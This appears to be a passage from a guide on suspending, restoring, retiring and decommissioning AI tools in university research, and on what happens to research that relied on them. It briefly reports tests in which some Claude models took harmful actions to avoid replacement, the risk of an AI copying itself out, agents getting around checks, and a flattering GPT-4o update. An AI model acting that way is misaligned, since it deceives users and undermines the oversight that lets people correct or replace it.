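The library cannot restore the old model, but it can adapt the service. Suppose lowering the pass mark brings recall back to about 95% but sends reviewers 2,500 abstracts per review instead of 1,000. Reading the extra 1,500 takes 12.5 hours, which makes the service less useful, but it still saves most of the 100 hours that hand screening would take.

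The library must not use the same abstracts to choose the new mark and to retest the service. If it lowers the mark until the service finds 380 of the 400, it has fitted the mark to those 400, and recall on new abstracts may be lower. It can choose the mark using abstracts from a recently finished review and keep the fixed test set for the final check.

A tool should also need a higher score to be restored than to avoid an alarm. The service triggers an alarm at 366 or fewer, but a score of 367 is too low for restoring it, because a service with a true recall of only 90% would reach 367 about one time in seven. If the library requires at least 374, that chance falls to about 1%, while a service that has fully recovered to 95% would still pass about 93% of the time. As with the alarm limits, these figures assume a fresh draw of abstracts for each test.

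A repair can also introduce new errors, so the library has to retest things that were never faulty. These include how many irrelevant abstracts the service passes on, whether any requests return blank answers, and whether the relevant papers it still misses have something in common. If the tool is an agent, the library should also retest its limits, because an updated version may get around a check that stopped the old one.

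A change can pass its tests and still be faulty, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable. By OpenAI's account, its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It first reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, then on 28 April began returning to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this because it still had the old model, but its customers had to wait for the company to act.

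### Approving the return

Some repairs need a new approval, while others need only a test. For high-risk systems, the Act requires a new assessment when a change is a "substantial modification". The European Commission describes this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change to a system it has bought takes on the provider's duties.

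Foreseeing repairs could be a practical shortcut for other tools too. When an approver first accepts a tool, they can approve the most likely repairs, such as restoring a named older snapshot. The owner can then make those repairs quickly, subject to a test.

| Repair | Test needed | Who approves the return |
|---|---|---|
| Same version, after an outage | Short test and a check for blank answers | Owner |
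| Return to a snapshot that the approver accepted earlier | Full fixed test set | Owner |
| New prompt or pass mark | Full fixed test set, with the change chosen on other abstracts | Approver |
| New model or untested snapshot | Complete acceptance test | Approver |
| New purpose, or wider permissions for an agent | New plan as well as a new test | Approver, starting from the first gate |

As at launch, the approver should not be the person who did the work. In the example, the library changed the pass mark, so the director of research has to decide.

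The record of the decision can be short: "12 March 2027. Service restored for drug trials only. Pass mark lowered; 378 of 400 test abstracts found; about 2,500 abstracts passed on per review. Weekly tests until 30 April. Authorised by the director of research." It should name a person rather than a department, because people may need to ask that person later why the evidence seemed good enough. The three teams also need to know about the change, or they will plan their reading around the old figure of 1,000 abstracts.

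It is safer to restore the service to one team for the first week, and to restore an agent's read-only access before its ability to submit samples, because fewer people will have to redo their work if the repair fails.

### Early suspension and its cost to research

The best-known suspension of a scientific AI tool came two days after its release. On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on millions of scientific papers, textbooks and other reference texts, with a public demonstration that could summarise research and write encyclopaedia-style articles. Scientists soon showed that it produced false but authoritative-sounding text, including invented references, and Meta took the demonstration offline on 17 November. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the model and complained that people had deliberately misused it.

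Meta took the Galactica demonstration offline, which in the Act's terms resembles disabling a system. Researchers could still download the model, and recalling the copies they already had would have been practically impossible. Meta did not bring the demonstration back, so the case offers no evidence about repair or retesting.

Galactica was also unusually easy to stop, because hardly anyone could have come to depend on a two-day-old demonstration. It is harder to suspend a tool that people have used in their work for a year. There are few detailed public accounts of such suspensions, including for 2025 and 2026, so the case for stopping early rests mostly on reasoning and on experience with other kinds of software.

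That case is strong when errors build up unnoticed. Each day of delay in the screening example adds 12 hours of rereading, and the errors take much more work to fix once a team publishes. A researcher who has built an argument on a tool's output may also struggle to give up that argument, even after learning that the tool was faulty.

But frequent pauses harm research. A laboratory may have a week of access to a shared instrument, or samples that will spoil, and a doctoral student's funding period keeps running while the library investigates. Researchers who lose an approved tool with 88% recall may also turn to an untested private chatbot that has unknown recall and leaves no log.

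Short, limited pauses avoid much of this conflict. An owner who can queue work for a day, or disable one function, can act on weaker evidence than one who can only switch everything off. Recording what each pause found also helps. If 15 of the last 20 pauses uncovered a real fault, the owner is probably waiting too long before pausing the tool.

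## Retiring a model or service

Unlike suspension, retirement is normally permanent. The provider of a hosted model decides when to retire it for every customer, while the university decides when to decommission its own tool.

Universities usually drop a tool for local reasons. It may have failed its tests too often, its contract may have ended, or the only person who could maintain it may have left. Providers retire models for reasons that have little to do with any one user.

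### Why providers retire models

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. According to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number. OpenAI's *Deprecations* cites reliability, a simpler choice for developers and declining usage as reasons for retiring a group of older models.

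Model usage declines quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales of model versions on OpenRouter. A leading version's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks. Developers announced a version's retirement after a median of 11 months, when it had a fortieth of its peak share, and stopped serving it after 16 months. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so a university that has spent weeks testing a model probably abandons it more slowly than these figures suggest.

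Researchers are likely to be among the last users of an old model, because a team halfway through comparing models has a strong reason to keep using it. Such a team brings in little revenue, however. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for "ongoing and comparative studies".

### How much notice providers give

The table shows the policies the three companies had published by late 2026. Google appears twice because it sells its models through two platforms with different rules.

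| Provider | Policy on notice | Recent example | Requests after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; possibly 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30 September to 30 November 2026 | Fail with a "not found" error |
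| Google, Gemini API | Announces dates model by model | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 18 February to 1 June 2026 | Fail, or go to a newer model |
| Google Cloud | Announces the date once the next stable version is out; blocks new users a month before | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: moved from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027 | Usually fail with a "not found" error |

OpenAI sometimes gives less than six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, and it gives no reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI's software interface can report a model's shutdown date, so a university can check for new dates automatically every day.

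Anthropic also gives most active models a date before which it does not plan to retire them, usually a year after release. The date for Claude Opus 5, which ran the dye campaign, is 24 July 2027. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic recommends as a replacement for several older models, was 15 October 2026. A team that moves to Haiku 4.5 now could have to move again in 60 days.

Google sometimes redirects requests instead of refusing them. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it, and began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its release notes, but a script that specifies version 3.7 keeps running without an error and gets its output from 3.8. Google had done much the same in March with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, after 11 days' notice.

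A model can also become unavailable to some researchers before it retires. Since 18 September 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, so a new team that wants to repeat someone else's study may be refused access. Retirement dates can differ between platforms too. A user on Google's developer forum pointed out in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* that the model had no shutdown date on one Google platform and a date of 20 October 2026 on the other. A university has to check the page for the platform it pays for, and check again later, because the dates change.

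Chat applications can give much less notice than developer services. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. The developer service had offered the later ChatGPT version of GPT-4o only under an alias, never as a dated snapshot. OpenAI removed the alias the same month, so researchers who used that version can no longer request it. Wu's study has a similar problem because it used GPT-4o mini to classify users' posts about GPT-4o, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027.

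### How late software moves off a retired model

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measures how software projects respond when a model retires. Kim searched GitHub, a public site for sharing code, for commits (recorded code changes) that moved a project off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The search returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of the commits to an official retirement.

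To check the automatic matching, two people independently read 300 of the matched commits. They agreed closely on most questions and judged only 62% of the matches to be genuine migrations. Most of the others updated a list of models or mentioned the model for some other reason. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after, so Kim corrected for this and estimated that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

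#### Late does not always mean broken

In the abstract, Kim describes these migrations as coming "after the application had started failing", which the data only partly support. The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a live application. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of a breakdown, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some projects had probably stopped using the model earlier and cleaned up the code later, and others were not running at all. Programmers may also have repaired a broken feature without mentioning it. Taken at face value, the figures imply that about a third of all migrations were repairs after shutdown.

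Some of the breakdowns were hard to see. In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations, or about 8%, the software hid the error and kept running. For example, one application that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

#### Does longer notice help?

An estimated 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Anthropic had given 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building assistants, and only 13% of migrations from it came after shutdown. Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by a little over 60%.

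The pattern is less regular for individual retirements. The percentages in this table are uncorrected, and Kim's table has 14% for the Assistants API where the text has 13%.

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Commits | Share after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
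| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Among these Anthropic models, the one with the longest notice had the highest share of late migrations. The GPT-4 vision preview had six months' notice and did no better. The apparent benefit of long notice therefore depends heavily on the Assistants API. Unlike the other retirements, this one required users to rewrite code rather than just change a model's name, and Kim notes that this may have made them plan ahead.

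Timing also makes the Assistants API look better than it should. It shut down on 26 August 2026, so Kim's data cover at most the next five weeks. Across all the retirements, only 27% of late migrations arrived within a month of shutdown. If late migrations from the Assistants API arrive at the same pace, its share will eventually rise to about 37%, which is still far below Anthropic's 89% but much closer to it than it first appears.

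Longer notice probably helps somewhat. The median migration came 158 days after the announcement, and a project moving at that pace would miss a 60-day deadline. But the study can't separate the effect of longer notice from differences between the providers, their customers and the products they retired. It also covers only public code that named the old model, so it shows little about how universities behave.

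### What preserved weights secure

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to limit the harm that retirement does to users and research. It also cites tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement, and the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own.

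The commitment means that Anthropic can bring an old model back, but it gives nobody outside the company a right to use one. It also does not cover the instructions, filters and software around the model, and it lasts only as long as the company exists.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it in its chat application for paying users and offers developers access on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally but has not promised the same for other models. Access on request is more useful for research than the chat application because it gives researchers control over more of the settings.

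An institution with its own copy of an open-weight model has to keep hardware and software that can run it, so it is sensible to start the archived copy once a year and repeat a few stored test questions.

### Guidance on decommissioning

Govern 1.7 of the NIST framework calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. According to Barrett and colleagues' summary of the accompanying advice, a policy should cover users' concerns, continuity of the work, connected systems, legal duties to keep data, possible later investigations, and the move to a replacement. This is a good list of topics, but it does not set out the order in which to do the work.

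*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) offers a more detailed protocol. It starts with defining what triggers a withdrawal and continues through 12 further steps, each with evidence an auditor could ask to see. Frimpong uses "debris" for whatever still affects an organisation after it switches off a system, such as wrong labels in its records, routines that assume the system still exists, and skills that staff have lost.

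One of the paper's examples is the Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, two years after the authority stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The example shows why switching a system off is not enough, but it is not evidence that the protocol works, because the authority did not use it. Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol. Barrett and colleagues have tried out their wider guidance on existing models, but no published study appears to have measured whether following Govern 1.7 makes a withdrawal safer.

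Frimpong also concedes that few organisations would adopt the protocol voluntarily, because they would have to document their own failures and name someone responsible. Frimpong therefore proposes that large buyers or regulators require it, with some protection for honest disclosure. Organisations should be less reluctant when a retirement is routine, since a library has little to hide when a provider shuts down a model that worked.

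### Decommissioning the screening service

In the invented example, the provider announces on 1 September 2027 that the screening service's snapshot will shut down on 31 October, 60 days later. The library can finish most of the work by day 45 and use the last two weeks to find anything it has missed.

| Day | Step | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | List everything that uses the snapshot | Usage by access key; owner of each dependent system |
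| 5 | Warn users | The message, with the last date for starting a review |
| 5–25 | Choose and test a replacement | Results on the fixed test set |
| 25–40 | Run the old and new services side by side | Abstracts on which they disagree |
| 40 | Approve the replacement and move new work to it | Named person's decision |
| 40–45 | Export records, then remove the old access keys | Final logs and a list of cancelled keys |
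| 45–60 | Look for anything that breaks | Error reports and repairs |
| 60 | Provider shuts down the snapshot | Date of the last successful request |
| 90 | Confirm that nothing still calls it; delete data nobody needs | Usage report showing no requests; deletion record |

#### Finding users and warning them

The library's register lists the review teams, but it may not include a student's script or a scheduled job set up a year ago. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by access key and model, which shows where the remaining requests come from if each team has its own key. If all the teams share a key, somebody has to search the code. In Kim's study, 94% of migrations changed program code, not only settings or documentation, and 26% changed the model's name in at least three files.

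A provider's retirement notice may never reach the library. Kim notes that providers email the account that created the API key, which may belong to a contractor, and that several projects learned of a retirement from an error message. A university should register the account with a shared email address that staff still read after the account's creator leaves.

Each team needs to know whether it can finish its review in time. A team with 2,000 abstracts left can probably finish on the old service. A team that is just starting should wait for the new one, because switching halfway through would leave it with two sets of exclusions to check and report.

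#### Choosing and testing a replacement

Providers recommend a successor for most retired models, but Wu concludes from the protests over GPT-4o that a newer version may not replace an older one for its users. The users in that study often valued the model's conversational style, whereas a review team cares about recall.

The replacement needs a complete acceptance test and, usually, a new prompt. Kim cites research showing that accuracy can fall substantially when people move a prompt to another model without adjusting it. Few projects check, and only 4.5% of the matched commits mentioned any evaluation in their description.

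Old settings may not work either. The latest version of Anthropic's developer interface rejects the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and Google has deprecated it. A library that used temperature zero to keep its results stable will have to measure how much the new model's answers vary between runs. It may also need another way to detect changes, since the B3IT method relies on temperature zero.

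Requirements about where data is processed can rule out a replacement model before anyone tests it. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a developer who had to keep data processing in Canada wrote that Google's recommended models seemed to support only global, American and European processing. A research tool that handles patient records might face the same problem, though one that handles only published abstracts would not.

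Replacing a fine-tuned model takes much more work than replacing one that is only prompted, because the extra training does not carry over. In Kim's study, the median migration added 6 lines of code for a project that only sent prompts and 693 for one with a fine-tuned model. OpenAI's customers may not be able to repeat the training on its platform, because from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs.

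#### Running both services

During the parallel run, both services process the same abstracts, and the old one still determines what reviewers receive. Suppose they process 3,000 abstracts and disagree on 300. A reviewer reads those 300 in two and a half hours and finds nine relevant papers that only the old service passed on and eight that only the new one did. The two services are about equally good on this material.

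Running the old and new services in parallel shows how the new one handles this month's abstracts, which the fixed test set cannot do. The parallel run supplements the test set but cannot measure recall, because nobody reads the abstracts that both services exclude.

#### Exporting records

Before it loses access to the old snapshot, the library should run the fixed test set on it one last time and save every answer. These answers will be the only way to check later whether an odd exclusion was typical of the old service. The library should also export the log of exclusions, the prompts, the settings and the earlier test results to storage that it controls. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its stored-prompt service and its evaluation dashboard, so a team that kept its prompts and tests only there had to export those too.

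#### Removing access early

Cancelling the old keys on day 45, before the provider shuts the model down on day 60, leaves time to repair forgotten scripts. If one fails, the library can restore its key for a few days while somebody fixes it. After the shutdown, nobody can bring the model back. A cancelled key also cannot leak or run up charges.

When a laboratory retires an agent's model, the agent's keys to drives and instruments remain valid. The laboratory has to cancel them too, or deliberately transfer them to the replacement after testing it.

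#### Keeping or deleting data

A funder or journal may require researchers to keep the records that support a published review, but data protection law generally requires a university to delete personal data it no longer needs. The library can often satisfy both requirements by keeping the identifier, decision, date and model version for each item and deleting the text. It should then check backups and the supplier's systems for other copies, because deleting the main copy does not remove them.

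#### Confirming that the old tool is gone

A month after shutdown, the library should check that no requests for the old snapshot appear in its usage report. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing still uses the snapshot, because software can hide failed requests. If the provider redirects requests for the old model, they may not fail at all, so the library has to search its code and logs for the model's name rather than for errors.

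Frimpong's protocol adds checks on people and records. If staff can no longer screen abstracts by hand, the library has lost its fallback and should arrange some practice. If the review database doesn't show which exclusions the service made, later readers may assume that a person made them. The written procedure may also still list 2,500 as the expected number of abstracts for reviewers when the new service passes on 1,200.

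### Copies that survive withdrawal

A provider can shut down a model it hosts, but not copies that other people have downloaded. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers who publish a model's weights, or let them leak, effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build with them. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Someone posted them publicly about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove them from circulation.

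Datasets spread in the same way. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, many of whom did not know they were in it. Copies remained on file-sharing sites. In 2021 Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reported that researchers were still using the dataset, which remained available partly through versions other people had derived from it.

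A withdrawal can discourage new downloads, but people who already have a copy may never hear about it. A university that withdraws its own model or dataset should leave a notice at the original address with the reason, the affected versions and a code that identifies the files. It should also write to known users and to anyone who maintains a derived version. Surviving copies of a faulty tool are a hazard, but they also let other researchers find out how the fault affected earlier work.

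### Longer support and its costs

Kim argues that longer notice would cost providers little, because only 8% of migrating projects move to another company. That figure covers lost customers but not the cost Anthropic emphasises, which is running computers to serve a model that gets a small fraction of its former use. No provider appears to publish that cost, so outsiders can't judge how much longer providers could afford to support a model.

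Keeping old models available can also be unsafe. An old model may lack newer safeguards or have a weakness that attackers have learned to exploit. OpenAI therefore allows itself to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft reserves a right to "emergency retirement". Researchers may still need such a model to study what went wrong, in which case restricting access to approved projects is better than leaving it open to everyone.

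Even stored weights carry some risk. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, argues that if a model is dangerous enough, Anthropic should break its promise to keep the weights, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy itself out. This objection is serious for a model with rare and dangerous abilities but much weaker for most retired models, since a thief would gain little from a model less capable than those anyone can download.

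A doctoral project often takes three or four years, while Anthropic usually guarantees a new model for one year and Microsoft sets retirement 18 months after launch. A long project will probably outlast its model under either policy, even with a few extra months of general support. Researchers would benefit more from a firm end date given at the start, so that they can schedule their comparisons early, and from limited access afterwards for those who need to repeat them. Anthropic's arrangement for Opus 3 is one example of such access. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after shutdown, though a small research group may not be able to afford it.

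## Research that relied on a faulty or retired tool

A provider can shut down a model at 60 days' notice, but a paper that relied on it may be cited for decades. If someone discovers a fault in the model after the results exist, the researchers have to find out which results it affected and whether they still hold. Once the provider has withdrawn the model, the researchers have to do this without running it again.

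### Dating the fault and tracing the results

In the screening example, the service passed its test on 1 February 2027 and failed it on 24 February, and the provider later said the change happened on 10 February. If one of the three review teams had finished screening by 9 February, the fault would not have affected its review, and the library would have to recheck about 22,000 exclusions instead of 33,000.

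If the provider had not replied, the library could have estimated the date of the change by sending the faulty model a few hundred abstracts from each day since 1 February and comparing the new answers with those in its log. Nearly all the answers would probably have matched for days after the change. Many more would have differed for earlier days, because a different model gave the original answers. The library would have had to do this before the provider replaced the faulty version.

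If the date remains unclear, the library should treat everything since the tool last passed a test as affected. A small fault may have started even earlier, because a tool whose recall fell from 95% to 93% would usually still pass the library's test. It is therefore worth checking earlier test results for a gradual decline.

The library can use the log to identify which reviews the exclusions belong to, but not to find out what happened to those reviews afterwards. A team may have shared its list of papers with another group, or a panel writing treatment guidelines may have used the team's results. Usually only the authors know this, so the library has to ask them, and it needs contact addresses that still work after a doctoral student has left.

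### Rerunning the work

In a review that the service screened entirely after the change, 72 of the 11,000 excluded papers are relevant. A rerun with the lowered pass mark sends about 1,500 of the excluded papers to reviewers, who should find about 42 of the relevant ones. This restores the 95% recall that the team accepted at the start, but the review still misses the other 30 or so relevant papers because they score too low.

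Rereading all 11,000 exclusions by hand would find about 63 of the 72 papers, allowing for human error. That is 21 more than the rerun, and it would take about 80 hours longer. The extra time is hard to justify for a quick survey of a field, but may be worthwhile for a review that will guide treatment.

Before the rerun, the team should write down what result would change its conclusion. It should also apply the review's original criteria to the recovered papers. Otherwise, authors who have already published will be tempted to find a reason to exclude a trial that conflicts with their conclusion. Ideally, whoever decides which trials to include does not know their results.

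If a tool copied numbers from papers into tables, the team can run it again on the same papers and compare the tables cell by cell. An agent that chose laboratory experiments is harder to check because each choice depended on earlier results. The laboratory can repeat the measurements, but it can't know which experiments a sound agent would have chosen.

### Does the conclusion change?

The number of recovered papers is a poor guide to how much they would change a review's result. Suppose the published review combined its trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and found that a drug reduced deaths by 15%. The table shows how two different sets of recovered papers would change that result.

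| Recovered studies | Combined effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% fewer deaths | 3% to 25% fewer |
| Several small trials that also found 15% fewer deaths | 15% fewer deaths | 4% to 24% fewer |
| One large trial that found no effect | 8% fewer deaths | 17% fewer to 1% more |

The small trials do not change the conclusion but make it slightly more certain. With the single large trial included, the evidence no longer clearly shows that the drug works, although the best estimate is still a benefit.

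### Notes, corrections and retractions

None of the three teams had published when the student reported the missing trial, so they can simply describe the fault and the rerun in their papers. If the fault had been discovered a year later, they would have had to tell their journals.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, updated its retraction guidelines in 2025. It also issued separate guidance on expressions of concern, which warn readers about a paper while doubts remain unresolved. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics updates retraction guidelines* includes an unofficial workflow based on both documents. Under this workflow, a correction suits a small error that leaves the conclusions intact and involves no misconduct, while a retraction requires clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or misrepresented. Scholastica, a company that makes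 publishing software, also lists a clarifying addendum, or note. For the screening fault, the choice might look like this:

| Result of the rerun | Suitable action |
|---|---|
| No new studies belong in the review, and every statement in the paper is still true | Note |
| Some numbers change, or the paper gave a recall figure that was wrong, but the conclusion holds | Correction |
| The conclusion is in serious doubt, and the rerun will take months | Expression of concern |
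| The conclusion no longer holds | Retraction, ideally with a corrected replacement |

The large trial in the previous example is a difficult case. The authors may ask for a correction, because their estimate still favours the drug and they did nothing dishonest. But readers will have concluded from the paper that the drug reduces deaths, and the evidence no longer shows this clearly. Retracting the paper and publishing a corrected version would serve readers better than a brief correction notice. The retraction notice should say that a tool failed, so that nobody mistakes an honest error for fraud.

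A team that never disclosed its use of the screening service could have its paper retracted even if the rerun changed nothing. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE now recommends retraction for forms of misrepresentation that include undisclosed involvement of AI.

*Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) argues that journals make honest correction unnecessarily hard. Software developers routinely patch bugs, but papers have no standard way to show that one section has changed and why. Authors must choose between a short erratum that later readers may miss and a retraction that can damage their careers, which gives them a reason not to look closely at a suspected fault. Preprint servers avoid much of this problem by letting authors post dated new versions.

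Later authors often miss even a retraction. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), researchers followed 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Work published a year or more after the retraction still cited 53% of them. Most of these had few such citations, and one received 637 of the 2,210. OpenAlex, the public index the researchers used, marks 392 of the 397 as retracted, so the citing authors could have found out. Some may have cited a paper to criticise it, but none of the 24 late citations that the researchers individually confirmed mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results.

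The same researchers searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific texts for training language models, and estimated that it contains about a third of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A faulty result could therefore appear in a literature tool's answer years later, so a team whose review is affected should write directly to anyone they know is using the review.

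### A software fault in published studies

The clearest recent case of a fault spreading through published research involves ordinary statistical software, not AI. Political scientists use gsynth, a package for the programming language R, to estimate the effect of a policy or event by predicting what would have happened without it. Green and Aronow (2026) show in *Undocumented Behavior in the gsynth R package and its Consequences* that versions before 1.3.1 could make these estimates look far too certain when users combined two particular options.

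The package should have measured uncertainty using its prediction errors on data it had not been fitted to. With those two options, it instead used its errors on the data it had been fitted to. These errors are smaller because a flexible model can follow that data very closely. In extreme cases they almost vanish, and nearly any estimate then looks statistically significant.

Green and Aronow identified three affected papers in the *American Political Science Review*, a leading journal. When they restored the missing step, most of the findings they reanalysed were no longer statistically significant, and none were when they used the package's currently recommended method. The effects may still be real, but these analyses are not good evidence for them.

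The fault was hard to trace because the package had used one name for two estimation methods. All three papers used the affected method but called it by the other's name, so readers had to check the code to see which method each paper had used. AI papers cause the same problem when they don't name the exact model snapshot.

The developer removed the faulty combination in December 2025, but Green and Aronow found no explanation in the documentation or release notes at the time. A researcher who installed the update would have had no reason to doubt an earlier paper. By April 2026 the documentation contained a clear warning.

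Xu, the package's author, also disputed the repair. Xu acknowledged the error within about two weeks of the first manuscript and broadly agreed that the three analyses were overconfident, but argued that restoring the missing step does not make the combination valid. A few findings also held up in Xu's own reanalysis under some settings. In September 2026, Green and Aronow reported that an AI-assisted audit of their work had found two more undocumented behaviours in the package, which their corrected version had inherited. They left both in place, so their rerun is not a perfect standard either. Checking an important result with a second, independent method is sensible because a repaired tool can still have faults.

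### How much research used models that are gone

Anyone can still install the old version of gsynth and see what it did, but researchers who used a hosted model cannot do this once the provider shuts the model down. Dong and colleagues measured how often this has happened in research on natural language processing. Of the 74,029 papers in their audit, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The table shows the status of those models in June 2026.

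| Closed models used in the paper | Papers | Share of the 20,575 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one deprecated version | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one version already shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every one already shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The 34.3% includes papers that tested five models, only one of which is no longer available, and most of the experiments in such a paper may still be repeatable. For the 1,348 papers in the last row, nobody can rerun any of the closed-model experiments through an official service.

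These figures are partly estimates. Only 14% of closed-model mentions gave an exact snapshot, so Dong and colleagues often had to use the dates for a whole family of models, such as GPT-4. They found no dated release for more than a quarter of the mentions, and they regard their totals as lower bounds. GPT-4 appears in 6,513 of the papers, and OpenAI scheduled its retirement for 23 October 2026. If the company kept to that date, the share of papers with at least one retired model is now probably well above a third.

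Wolfrath and colleagues found that 3,715 of 8,931 model mentions in biomedical papers, or about 42%, involved a model that had been retired before publication or would be retired within two years after it. In 256 of these mentions, the model had already been retired by the publication date. In an extreme case, a third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

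The paper gives the end date of its search as March 2026 in the abstract and July 2026 in the methods, and the number of abstracts as 61,077 in one place and 65,955 in another. March and 61,077 are probably correct, because the yearly counts stop after the first quarter of 2026 and a percentage in the results matches only the smaller total. The 42% figure does not depend on which date or total is correct.

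That 42% is now too low. Wolfrath and colleagues listed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down both in January 2027. Counting every mention of these two models would raise the share to about 58%, though the true figure is somewhat lower because papers from before mid-January 2025 fall outside the two-year limit.

Researchers are also abandoning models faster. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 language models in scientific papers up to 2025. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, but use of those released in 2023 peaked after a year and a half. The time a model spent at or above half its peak use fell by 23% with each later release year. The trend may be exaggerated, because recent models were included in this comparison only if their use had already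 peaked, but it persisted when Trišović excluded models below a minimum age. Even if the provider keeps a model running, few people have a reason to check the papers that relied on it once most users have stopped using it.

### Attempts to repeat published studies

Repeating a study takes more than a working model. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences and tried to rerun the studies that used OpenAI's models.

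| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Examined | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Seemed to provide complete code and data | 18 |
| Complete enough to run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

Dong and colleagues cite this study as showing that none of 85 papers could be fully reproduced. That makes the result sound worse than it was, because Angermeir and colleagues managed to run only five. But it is also a serious finding that so few would run.

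Retired models affected fewer papers than other problems did. Of the original 85 papers, 35 had provided no code or data. Among the 18 that looked promising, six had missing files, six had problems with the versions of other software, and four or five (the paper gives both counts) were affected by retired models. Keeping every old model online would therefore have helped only a few of these studies.

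Some of the differences in the reruns were large. One study had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of its Python programs into other languages. When Angermeir and colleagues reran part of the experiment 15 times, the success rate never rose above 56%. The original paper had not named a GPT-4 snapshot, so they had to choose one. Nobody can now tell whether the original figure was wrong, the snapshots differed, or the rebuilt software behaved differently.

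Badges for good research materials were an unreliable guide to their later condition. The Association for Computing Machinery awards an "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable" badge to papers whose code and data reviewers have checked. About a year later, half of the papers with this badge had incomplete, broken or poorly documented materials. Angermeir and colleagues could not tell whether the original checks had been too lenient or the materials had deteriorated since.

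### Re-execution and truth

Re-execution means running a published experiment again with the same model, data and settings. It can reproduce a false result perfectly. Anyone who runs the old gsynth with the two options will get the same misleading certainty every time. Dong and colleagues say they studied only re-execution, not whether the papers' claims are true.

A true result can also remain valid after the model that produced it is retired. After the screening service's snapshot has shut down, a reader may ask whether a review missed an important trial. The team can look for the trial in the log and read it. They don't need to run the service again, because whether the trial belongs in the review depends on the trial itself.

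The best reply to the worry about retired models is that other researchers can test important conclusions on other models. For many claims, this provides better evidence than rerunning the original study. If a paper reports that adding examples to a prompt helps language models summarise code, success with five current models is stronger evidence for the general claim than an exact repeat with the original model.

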